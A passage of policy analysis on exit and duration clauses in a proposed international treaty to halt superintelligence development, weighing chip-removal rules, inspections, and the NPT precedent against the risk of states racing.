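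A strict exit clause appeals to a government that already believes ASI would kill everyone, because it binds rivals too. Helfer's argument also applies less well here than to most treaties, which can survive one departure. But many governments would join while still unsure about the danger, and they would want to be able to leave if the evidence changed. The United States and China, whose membership is essential, give up the most by accepting the clause. A small country that depends on imported chips gives up little, since it would struggle to get chips outside the treaty anyway.

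A milder clause might keep most of the protection. A leaving state could keep its chips as long as inspectors stayed at its data centers, and would have to remove or disable them only if it wanted the inspectors gone. A state that left over a violation the technical body had confirmed could be exempt from removing or disabling its chips unless the violator did the same. Both changes would let states give up less by joining, but the second would leave two rivals with working chips free to race, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

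Negotiators could also limit how long the commitment lasts. Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration, whereas the NPT began with a 25-year term, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995. Governments might accept strict exit terms more easily for ten years than forever. But they would know when the limits might end, and some would spend the last years preparing to race.
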